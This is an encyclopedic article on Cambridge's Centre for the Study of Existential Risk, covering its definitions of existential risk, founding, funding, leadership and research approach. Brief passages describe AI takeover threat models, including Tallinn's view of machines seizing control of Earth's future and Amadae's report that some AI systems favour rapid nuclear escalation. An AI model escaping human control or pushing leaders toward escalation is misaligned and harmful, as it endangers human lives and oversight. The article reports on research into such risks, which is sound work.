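# Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: its history, research and approach to catastrophe

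## What the centre studies and the terms it uses

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies events that could kill most people, bring down civilisation or end the human species, and looks for ways to make them less likely or easier to survive. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. It is now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023 and which also houses two centres concerned with AI, according to the institute's *About* page. The director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki in 2025. She works on nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to her staff profile on the institute's site, *Sonja Amadae*.

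CSER deliberately studies a wide range of subjects. In early 2025 its listed research areas included global systemic risk, biotechnology, AI, the global environment and global justice. It also studies nuclear weapons, and in 2026 it released a free textbook and course on them with colleagues in Helsinki, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. Feder's (2026) Physics Today article, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, describes epidemiologists and physicists at the centre working alongside economists and political scientists. Some of the staff have spent time in government agencies. One developed a bond index intended to show large investors where their money goes, so that they can avoid funding fossil fuels or AI if they wish. The centre also runs a one-year master's degree, whose first students graduated in July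 2026.

### What counts as existential

People who study existential risk do not all mean the same thing by it. The phrase comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" cut down its potential. The first outcome is roughly human extinction, although, taken literally, the definition would not cover human extinction if some other intelligent life from Earth carried on with its prospects intact. The second covers futures in which people survive but can never again achieve much of what they might have. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI-safety researchers discuss their work, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example.

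Bostrom classified risks by how widely the harm spreads and whether its victims can recover. He called a risk existential only if it is both global and "terminal", meaning its victims cannot recover. He called all other global risks "endurable".

The centre usually describes its subject differently, as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse". That wording comes from the home page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and CSER's *About us* page states the centre's aim in nearly the same words. Collapse here means, roughly, a rapid, large and lasting loss of population, state institutions or economic complexity. The loss need not be permanent, so the term includes a collapse that takes three hundred years to mend.

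Suppose a war kills half of humanity, about four billion people. Governments fall, trade stops, and the survivors' descendants take three centuries to rebuild a world as rich and populous as today's. Bostrom's definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. He wrote of a similar case that a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but would count as endurable. The centre's working definition clearly includes the war, because civilisation collapsed.

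This might look like a quarrel over a label. It stops looking like one when somebody has to decide what to work on. Nobody can know in advance that the survivors would recover, so a researcher has to work with chances. Here are some invented ones. Say that the war has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, that it would bring down civilisation in nine cases out of ten, and that humanity would fail to recover in one case out of fifty. Then:

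- counting collapse, the war contributes 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 per cent, of existential risk;
- counting only permanent loss, it contributes 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent.

The war can be compared with an engineered virus that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. Two researchers who have the facts right and agree on every probability can still rank these threats differently. One who counts only permanent loss should rate the virus as five times the risk of the war, while one who counts collapse should rate the war as nine times the risk of the virus.

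The questions worth studying change with the ranking. If only permanent loss matters, researchers need to know what could stop the war's survivors from rebuilding, or kill the last of them. If collapse matters in itself, it is worth knowing how food supplies fail, why some states hold together under strain, and what happened to past societies that broke down. The centre works on all of these questions.

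Bostrom said explicitly that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, but his critics think the classification does harm all the same. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls his bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because mass suffering short of extinction falls beneath it. The centre's wording is not simply broader than Bostrom's, however. He would count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if food was plentiful and the power stations still worked. It is hard to see how this would count under the centre's working definition, since humanity would not have gone extinct and civilisation would not have collapsed.

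Cambridge has also used more than one wording. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, when he was the centre's executive director, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the centre used a definition very close to Bostrom's: a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, describes an existential risk as one that threatens "our entire species". Taken strictly, that would exclude most of the staff's work on climate change. CSER's home page describes its subject as "existential and global catastrophic risks", which is the best guide to the work and adds another term, "global catastrophic risk".

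### Catastrophes, hazards and systems

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life across the world, or of the breakdown of systems that people everywhere depend on, whether or not humanity recovers. The review article *Extinction of the human species* says the term has no "single crisp definition". Berlinski, in *The Apocalyptic Magisterium*, reports that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold at ten million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Second World War exceeded the death threshold several times over. Ten million is about one in eight hundred of the people now alive, so the imaginary war above would kill about four hundred times that many. The category is therefore very wide and includes nearly every existential risk, except for odd cases like the comfortable dictatorship.

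Three more terms describe how a disaster causes harm. The hazard is the harmful event or process, exposure is who and what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when it strikes. If a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun over half the world for two summers, the eruption would be the hazard. The farms under the dimmed sky would be exposed to it, along with everyone who eats what they grow. A country that imports most of its food and stores only a few weeks' supply would be far more vulnerable than one with two years of grain in store, even if the sky were equally dark over both.

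Separating the three is useful because they call for different remedies. Nobody can stop the eruption, but governments can store grain. With a nuclear war, diplomats can try to prevent the hazard while planners reduce the vulnerability.

These words come from the study of ordinary disasters such as floods and earthquakes, and the centre has helped apply them to larger ones. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) say they worked with the centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance on a 2023 briefing note about hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. The note built on hazard definitions that UNDRR and ISC drew up in 2020.

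*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introductory textbook that Rees helped to edit, applies the same vocabulary to the study of existential risk. It adds how societies respond to the list of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, since a response can add to the harm. If every grain exporter bans exports after a bad harvest, for example, a shortage that the world could have shared becomes a famine in importing countries.

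The same book presents today's global risks as systemic, meaning that they arise from the links between systems, so that one failure sets off others. Rees told Feder that the two things he fears most are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global networks for electricity and the internet. A power cut kills few people directly, but water pumps, cold stores and the payment systems through which shops order food all need electricity. If the power stays off for long enough across a wide enough area, people go hungry even where the harvest was normal, an effect that a study of power stations alone would miss.

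### Longtermism and the neighbouring groups

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding one. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as present people and that there could be enormously many of them. If so, an event that permanently closes off the future is far worse than one that kills billions but allows a recovery. People who accept both Bostrom's definition and longtermism therefore give great weight to whether a catastrophe is permanent. A person can also want to prevent nuclear war because it would kill people alive now, which requires no view about the far future.

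The centre has had links with three other groups. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's centre at Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024; Bostrom also advised the Cambridge centre in its early years. A cluster of organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area works mainly on the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. *Apocalypse Soon*, a 2014 article in The New Republic, listed one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, as a counterpart of the two English centres. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Together with longtermism, it did much to popularise the idea of existential risk, according to *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (E-International Relations, 2022).

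### Why study the risks together

Most institutes that work on threats of this size choose one, usually climate change or nuclear war. The centre is one of what Feder calls a handful that work on several. A small staff covering volcanoes, viruses and nuclear weapons may know less about each than specialists do, which raises the question of why the work shouldn't be left to the specialists.

Amadae's answer begins with food shortages, which can follow a volcanic eruption, extreme events brought by climate change or a nuclear winter. An eruption puts particles into the upper atmosphere that reflect sunlight. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. E-International Relations cites a 2019 paper by Coupe and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia lowers the average temperature at the Earth's surface by 10°C. Climate change causes shortages through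 heat, drought and flood. Much of what would help people without food is the same in each case, and Amadae concludes that measures to build resilience "can be helpful for multiple risks".

Stephen Luby, a public-health physician at Stanford, is helping to design a bioreactor that would capture waste methane and turn it into protein for fish farming. He told Feder that it would help in a food shortage if it can be made profitable. The design does not depend on what caused the shortage. Measures that protect against several threats are also better value. A grain reserve that seems too expensive as insurance against volcanoes alone may be worth buying if it also covers droughts and war.

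This is a good argument, but it applies to surviving a disaster, not to preventing one. The measures that would prevent a nuclear war have nothing to do with volcanoes, and stored grain won't stop what Rees describes to Feder as "a lone person in a lab" from making a pathogen. A general centre needs a different justification for its work on prevention.

Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, says worries about AI are generally about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. Amadae gives an example in the University of Cambridge article on nuclear weapons. Leaders deciding whether to launch may have about fifteen minutes, and in that time they might fall back on the advice of an AI system. Some systems, she says, tend to favour rapid escalation. The danger comes from the combination, and specialists may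 miss it because a missile expert may not know how such a system behaves under pressure, while an AI expert may not know how little time leaders have. Somebody has to notice the danger before anyone can prevent it, for instance by keeping the software out of the decision.

Neither Amadae nor Holz compares what general and specialist centres have achieved, so the case for a general centre rests on reasoning and examples. The examples are strongest where risks share a consequence, like hunger, or a mechanism, like a hurried launch decision. They give much less reason to study asteroid tracking and vaccine design in the same centre.

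## How the centre was founded, 2012 to 2015

Martin Rees had worried about threats to humanity for decades before Cambridge had a centre to study them. As a student he was involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in the 1980s with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. His book *Our Final Century* (2003) warned that humans had become capable of wiping themselves out. The American edition, *Our Final Hour*, dropped the question mark that originally ended the British title, according to CSER's *10 Year Anniversary* (2021). After becoming president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, in 2005, Rees spent more of his time on science policy and kept pressing Cambridge to do the same.

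The other two founders, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, met by chance in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen while attending the same conference. Price asked Tallinn what he was working on, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people that AI could endanger humanity. He added that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was at least as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price knew of the idea but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone who had made his career in software.

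Price was about to move to Cambridge to take up a chair in philosophy named after Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons. He already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) wrote that he saw a role for himself as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles.

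According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that the three could meet, and at that meeting they agreed to set up the centre. Hebden gives no date, but the lecture was almost certainly *The intelligence stairway* (2012), which Tallinn gave at Corpus Christi College on 1 February that year for the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which links Cambridge researchers with policymakers.

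On each step of Tallinn's "stairway", something gains control of the Earth's future and then produces its successor. The first was self-copying genetic material, which eventually evolved into humans. Human technology has since largely replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future. The next step is machines more capable than the people who built them. Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, reported that Tallinn thought ecological catastrophe almost inevitable once such machines were in control. He expected them to appear by mistake, through a programming bug, and hoped that regulation could prevent this. He did not know how probable any of this was, but argued that the chance was above zero and so deserved attention.

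That is a weak argument on its own, since many things have a chance above zero and nobody can attend to them all. Price made a fuller case in his essay, although he said he had not yet seen good reason to be as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He argued that human intelligence developed under tight biological limits, since the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly a thousand calories a day. The brain has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it is the reason people dominate other species. Machines would not have those limits, so they might come to do what brains do much faster and better. People would then lose that advantage.

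Some of Price's opponents thought that computers would always lack something that human minds have. He replied that the danger depends on how well a machine can control its surroundings. An automated furniture factory that took over the resources people live on would be dangerous even if it could never write philosophy. Other opponents pointed to AI's poor record up to that time. Price answered that the brain is a physical object, so it must be possible in principle to find out how it works and build something similar. He conceded that the task might prove too hard for the foreseeable future, or that biology might already have reached the limit of what intelligence can be. His argument makes dangerous machines a serious possibility but does not show that they are likely or near, and he concluded only that somebody ought to study the matter.

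### What the founders wanted

The centre might have dealt only with AI if Tallinn's worry alone had shaped it. Hebden reports that Rees's influence soon led it to take on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate, usually to cool it). Rees's own writing on these risks gave most attention to biotechnology.

Price wrote that the founders used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. He accepted that an asteroid or a volcano could also wipe people out, but he thought that scientists had studied natural dangers fairly well and that these were probably smaller. The centre has since dropped the restriction to risks from technology.

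The founders also wanted different things from a research centre. Tallinn recalled three visions at the anniversary panel in 2021: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the topic's impact in the world, and one devoted to "hardcore" academic research. CSER's account of the panel does not attribute the visions to particular founders, though the links to government were presumably Rees's idea.

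The centre's website went up in June 2012, and Price dates the centre's existence, at least online, from then. For some time it was little more than a website.

### The announcement and the reaction

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer were proposing a new centre. The project had no premises, research staff or long-term money. Its founders then called it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and they planned to launch the centre the following year.

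Newspapers and websites emphasised robots in their coverage of the planned centre. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, collected headlines about killer robots, a robot apocalypse and a "Terminator centre". The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture from the film, though its text also mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. The Daily Mail wrote of a centre for "terminator studies", and India's Millennium Post repeated the phrase in *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012). The Next Web reported in *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) that the researchers were planning "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover.

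Other coverage was more sober. In the Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) let Price explain his views at some length, as did Legge (2012) in The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?*, but both wrote almost entirely about AI. In New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) gave nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change as much attention as robots.

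The emphasis on AI in press coverage was already present in the university's own announcement. It began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965, and was mostly about what might happen if somebody built one. Price told the university's press office that gorillas are dying out because people control the places where they live, not because people are hostile to them. The comparison explains well how AI might do harm without malice, but gives no indication that the centre would also study viruses and the climate.

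Much of the scepticism was closer to teasing than to argument. An English professor who studies superheroes wrote the centre an open letter, The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, congratulating its founders on being willing to look sillier than he did. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* did offer an argument, that AI was perhaps the least likely of the four threats on the centre's list to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". That was a fair reason in 2012 to put nuclear weapons, which did exist, ahead of AI, but not to ignore AI altogether, because Price was talking about this century or the next.

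The post on Practical Ethics examined why sceptics dismissed the risk from AI. If experts disagreed widely about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, it argued, nearly everybody would pay astronomers to find out. Nobody would pay for research into the risk of summoning demons, because the chance of a disaster is too low to justify the work. Many people put dangerous AI in the same class as the demons at a glance, because it sounded absurd or because they did not want to be seen taking it seriously. The post called this habit the "silliness heuristic". The habit works well enough on everyday nonsense, but it is a poor guide to events unlike anything in people's experience. Since experts did disagree about AI, the post concluded that its risks should be investigated, as the asteroid's would be.

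This fills a gap in Tallinn's argument in the lecture. A large possible harm, real disagreement among experts and a decent prospect of learning more are together a good reason to spend some money on research, while a chance above zero is not enough on its own. The post left open how much to spend.

### An eminent board

Price had expected ridicule. He told the Associated Press that people tended to see AI risk as a "flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". In the university's announcement, he asked what better place there was than Cambridge to make such questions academically respectable. He argued that if the risks were real, serious researchers added to the danger by avoiding the subject for fear of looking foolish.

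As part of the same plan, the founders chose extremely well-respected people for the advisory board "to counter any perception of flakiness", Price told Hebden. By the summer of 2013 the board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Elon Musk was also an adviser by early 2015.

A famous board can get an idea a hearing, though it has no bearing on whether a risk is real, and Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of viruses or software. Price believed the centre's board had helped in this way. He said in 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". The change was real, but it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Cambridge, because leading AI developers had begun to voice worries of their own in the months before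 he spoke. The embarrassment surrounding the subject also took time to fade. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the centre's early postdoctoral researchers, remembered worrying when she arrived that people would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering" or a vanity project.

### Turning a website into a centre

The practical help came largely from Oxford. After the announcement, Price approached FHI, Bostrom's centre, about applying together for research money. FHI made the new centre one of its highest priorities and lent it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh part-time. He was a geneticist by training who managed research projects at FHI. A donation from Tallinn paid for his time at the new centre, as well as for lectures, workshops, public outreach and writing grant applications. About nine months after the announcement, the centre became officially based at Cambridge's Centre for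 Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which provided logistical support.

Accounts differ on when Ó hÉigeartaigh started. Hebden gives November 2012, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* and a biography on CSaP's website, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, date his work on establishing the centre from 2013. The earlier date probably refers to his first contact with Price. He moved into fundraising in January 2013 and became the centre's part-time acting manager that summer. He became executive director in October 2014 but did not leave FHI in Oxford until April 2015, so he was helping to run FHI for more than two years while building the Cambridge centre.

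His first big job was an application to the European Research Council, which funds academic research across Europe. In January 2013 the two centres asked it to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year project that would have been the centre's first full research programme. Price, Rees and Bostrom were to lead it with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and on what people owe to later generations. The bid got through the first two rounds but failed at a very late stage, around the end of the year. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn also failed.

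The applicants said that reviewers had ranked both bids highly. They thought the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline. This is their own explanation, but a later award gives it some support. In August 2015 the same council gave Bostrom €2 million to study how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The council was therefore willing to fund work on the subject, and it may have found a decision theory project under one philosopher easier to approve than a whole new science.

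Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people imagine a university will fund any centre with famous names attached, and "that's not what happens". In the meantime the centre had no research staff, and its work was mostly bringing people together. In February 2014 the three founders lectured in Cambridge on surviving the twenty-first century. CSER presented the event with the local groups of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, two effective altruism organisations. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote a case study on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

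The German government's scientific attaché approached the centre in October 2013. This led to a one-day meeting in September 2014, at which the centre's advisers, German policymakers and the heads of large German research networks discussed AI, biotechnology and ways of spotting new risks early. Two more workshops followed that year. The British Foreign Office organised a closed workshop in October on managing risk in biotechnology. The other workshop, which Hebden says Volkswagen hosted in December, was on research into how flu spreads. The centre returned to that subject in early 2015, when it opened a seminar series with a debate on experiments that make bird flu more transmissible.

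### Puerto Rico and the first researchers

From 2 to 5 January 2015, leading AI researchers from universities and companies met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI's benefits and dangers. No journalists attended. The conference produced an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI, and Elon Musk afterwards gave $10 million for research grants on AI safety.

The centre's part in this is less clear. CSER called itself a co-organiser when announcing a seminar the next month. The Future of Life Institute is an American organisation, founded in 2014, that works on large risks from technology. Its *AI conference* (2015) describes the meeting as the institute's first conference. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) also credited the institute with organising the meeting, and said the institute and Tallinn had paid for it. CSER (2017) later named only the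 institute as organiser. The centre may well have helped with the planning, but its firmest links to the event are through individuals, with Tallinn as a funder and Musk as an adviser.

By then the fundraising had begun to work. On 22 March 2015 CSER advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". The advertisement suggested three topics: the ethics of such risks, with Dasgupta; ways of looking ahead for new ones, with the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland; and responsible innovation, with CSaP. Applicants could also propose their own topics. But in April Hebden wrote that the centre still "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place".

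Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, arrived from Google in September. Yang Liu came from Columbia University in October to work on decision theory and its bearing on long-term AI. The centre also hired Bonnie Wintle, from an Australian institute for biosecurity risk, to lead the work with Sutherland from February 2016. By then Price was spending half his time as academic director. On 5 October the centre advertised four more posts, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers within a year.

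## Leadership, funding and place in the university since 2015

Cambridge's 2024 advertisement for a new director, which the job board Jobijoba (2024) copied, dated the centre's establishment to 2015. That date makes sense if a research centre begins when it has researchers, as this one did by the end of 2015. The centre had no endowment, a large sum invested to provide income every year, so it relied on grants. A grant pays for specific work over a fixed number of years, and the jobs that depend on it end when the money runs out unless someone has found more.

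Even a small staff would need a large endowment. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) lists a salary of £37,694 to £46,049 a year for a researcher with a doctorate at the centre. If an endowment paid out 4 per cent a year, £1 million would produce £40,000, roughly one such salary before pension contributions and other costs. Ten researchers would need more than £10 million.

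### The main funders

The centre's first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risks, which Price led for three years. According to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the plan was to start with a rough model of what people need in order to study and manage such risks, put parts of it into practice, and then correct it based on what worked and what failed.

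Rees led the next project, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* divides into three strands. Researchers would forecast global risks and model the links between them, design policies for managing the risks, and build a community of people in government, industry and elsewhere who would use the results. The foundation now called the first project a pilot, although that project had received more money per year, about $915,000 compared with $535,000 for its successor.

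Fourteen months passed between the end of one Templeton grant and the start of the next. The Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, gave the centre a grant towards salaries that probably helped to fill the gap. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) shows that the centre received more than all the other recipients put together. Most recipients had to find matching funds, usually from outside the university.

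Other funders were particularly interested in AI. CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact* announced a grant that the centre would share with FHI for policy and technical research on the development of machine intelligence. The Future of Life Institute awarded the grant with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports many effective altruist projects. Musk's share probably came from the $10 million he gave after the Puerto Rico conference.

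The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn funds work on large risks, has also supported the centre, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*, an entry in a grants database, records a later award, funded by Tallinn, to a Cambridge programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
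|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | Managing Extreme Technological Risks |
| Future of Life Institute, with money from Open Philanthropy and Musk (CSER) | £1 million, shared with FHI | Probably 2015 | Research on AI |
| Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Five years, agreed in March 2018 | Salaries |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | A Science of Global Risk |
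| Survival and Flourishing Fund (EA Forum) | Over $200,000 | Total by June 2022 | Support for the centre |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Longterm Wiki) | $280,000 | 2024 | AI: Futures and Responsibility |

Smaller gifts were also important, especially before the Templeton money arrived. Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran a New York fund that invests in new companies, paid for a year of the centre's activities. CSER said these included workshops, lectures, publicity, grant-writing and fundraising.

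### What grants do to jobs and subjects

Staff at several levels have had fixed-term contracts. The centre once advertised for a manager to supervise the postdoctoral researchers and plan their projects. It had three years' funding for the post "in the first instance", according to PreventionWeb's *Academic Programme Manager, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, and expected the manager to help find more. In 2024 the centre sought two assistant professors to design and teach its master's degree. They would have four-year contracts and be expected to apply for outside grants, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024). In 2026 the university sought a researcher on a contract until 31 July 2029, "due to limited funding".

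A researcher in this position has to publish in time to get the next job. That probably favours questions answerable in two or three years, which is awkward for a centre that studies rare events over the coming century. Supervisors also lose time to applications. Many researchers elsewhere depend on successive grants and face the same problems, but a faculty with permanent lecturers can continue working on a subject when a grant ends, and the centre had much less of that security.

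The grants' effect on what the centre studied is harder to judge. The first Templeton project was about technology, which matched the founders' interest in dangers that people create. The second covered global risks in general, and the foundation's examples included pandemics and the loss of species. But the centre's researchers helped to write these proposals, and they had been working on biodiversity and the climate before the second grant began. The foundation may therefore have paid for work they already wanted to do, rather than changing the centre's agenda.

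The Evidence Exchange is a clearer case of funding changing the direction of the centre's work. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funding agency, pays for this programme, which aims to improve the use of academic evidence in policymaking. The centre's new researcher will concentrate on local and combined authorities, running training and workshops and helping officials use research. The University of Cambridge mentions resilience, preparedness and new technologies such as AI as particular interests. A council that plans well for a long power cut is useful in a catastrophe, but helping councils use research is only loosely related to studying human extinction. The centre would probably have spent the money on something else if it had been free to choose.

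### Tallinn, Musk and independence

Tallinn has been a founder, adviser and donor, and he continued to donate after providing seed money. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, so someone with a financial interest in an AI company has helped pay for academic research on the dangers of AI. Musk was an adviser and a source of grant money, and he later founded his own AI company.

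Tallinn was warning about AI long before Anthropic existed, so his investment in the company can hardly explain his views. But the conflict of interest does not depend on his motives. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is behaving recklessly might hesitate to say so if their next contract depends partly on one of its investors, even if Tallinn would welcome the criticism.

The funders' public summaries of these grants include no rule to keep donors out of research decisions, but short summaries seldom would, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Having several donors offers some protection against the influence of any one of them. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave over $4.3 million for the two projects, about nine times the total of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two entries in the table. Those entries leave out Tallinn's direct gifts, so the true ratio of Templeton's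 funding to his is lower, but the centre did not depend on him alone, at least during the Templeton years.

### Directors and reorganisations

Price, as academic director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as executive director, took part in the first of two reorganisations, which gave AI its own research centre at Cambridge. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research, had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop the university's proposal. The trust agreed to fund what became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with Price as its director, according to the Future of Life Institute.

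The new centre would study the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers. CSER continued to work on AI but no longer had to cover the whole subject for the university. The two centres shared people from the start, and Price was still responsible for CSER's grant from the Isaac Newton Trust in 2018.

Catherine Rhodes later served as executive director of CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to lead it as interim director. In May 2023 CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over that July. He had run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, and had advised the US Department of Homeland Security on long-range dangers to infrastructure. He had also studied a warning of catastrophe that went wrong in *Fatal Misconception*, a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". Experts had predicted famines,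 but birth rates fell instead.

The centre could afford him with money from the Future of Life Institute, which published a $1 million grant to the centre on 5 July 2023. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support over the previous year had let the centre fund a director for five years. The centre could not have recruited one otherwise.

In the second reorganisation, four months after Connelly started, Cambridge brought CSER, the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-inspired AI together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute belongs to the university's School of Arts and Humanities, alongside the faculties of Philosophy, Classics and Music. This is a surprising place for researchers who study volcanoes and viruses, but less so given that a philosopher helped to found CSER.

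CSER kept its name and its own director, who now also sits on the institute's executive management board. The institute already ran two postgraduate programmes when CSER began planning its master's degree, so the new course's teachers had experienced colleagues nearby. The move gave CSER a firmer place in the university, but the fixed-term contracts continued, and the next director's contract was shorter than most.

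### A one-year post

Connelly left after about a year and a half to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia, but stayed on the centre's advisory board. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a one-year post from 13 January 2025. The new director could work full-time or part-time, or on secondment from another employer. The year would give the centre time to argue for a permanent post, "conditional on the success" of its new master's degree.

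The connection with the degree is presumably money. Students pay fees every year, and a course, unlike a research project, needs permanent staff. But Cambridge planned to admit the first students in October 2025, so a director who arrived on time would have reached the end of the contract after only one term of teaching. By then the centre could have had application numbers and student feedback on the lectures, but no graduates.

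Universities often make a short appointment when somebody leaves unexpectedly, so the one-year term is not alarming on its own. The condition is more revealing, as is the director's advertised duty to lead efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". After employing researchers at the centre for nine years, Cambridge had still not settled whether it would last. CSER did not explain in the advertisement why it was offering one year when it had found money for five in 2023.

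Amadae took over in March 2025. She has tenure at Helsinki, according to *Professor S. M. Amadae*, her profile at the Institute for Technology and Humanity. That would fit a secondment, but the profile does not give the terms of her appointment. It still listed her as director in June 2026, so she had been in the job for longer than the advertised year. The university had either extended her contract or agreed to a longer one at the start.

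### The first endowed chair

After Amadae's arrival, the university announced that Carl Feinberg, a friend of Rees who made his fortune developing software for global markets, had endowed a professorship at the centre. Feinberg had discussed with Rees and Connelly how he could best support the centre. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the gift as a "multi-million-dollar endowment" but does not give the exact sum. According to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, Feinberg asked the university to put Rees's name in the title, so the holder will be the Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk.

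The centre now has an endowment. A chair funded by investment returns should outlast any particular grant, and its holder will have less reason to worry about pleasing the next donor. Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", which seems about right, since it secures only one professorship. Amadae hoped that it would encourage other donors to give on the same scale.

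On 16 December 2025 the university advertised another post at the centre, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), with a salary of between £47,389 and £59,966. The university called the master's degree "popular" and mentioned "several recent appointments" at the centre. That suggests growth, but the new post is also fixed-term. In September 2026 the university was still asking the public for donations to the centre.

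## Classifying risks by vulnerable systems and failed responses

The centre usually classifies catastrophes using a scheme that Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), a paper supported by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Most earlier research had followed one event, such as an asteroid impact, through to the deaths it would cause around the world. The 2018 scheme describes every scenario in three parts: the critical system that breaks, how the harm spreads worldwide, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Avin, Wintle and colleagues had presented the idea at the centre's first conference on catastrophic risk in 2016. The editors who reprinted the paper in 2024 wrote that it had provided a framework for much of the centre's research.

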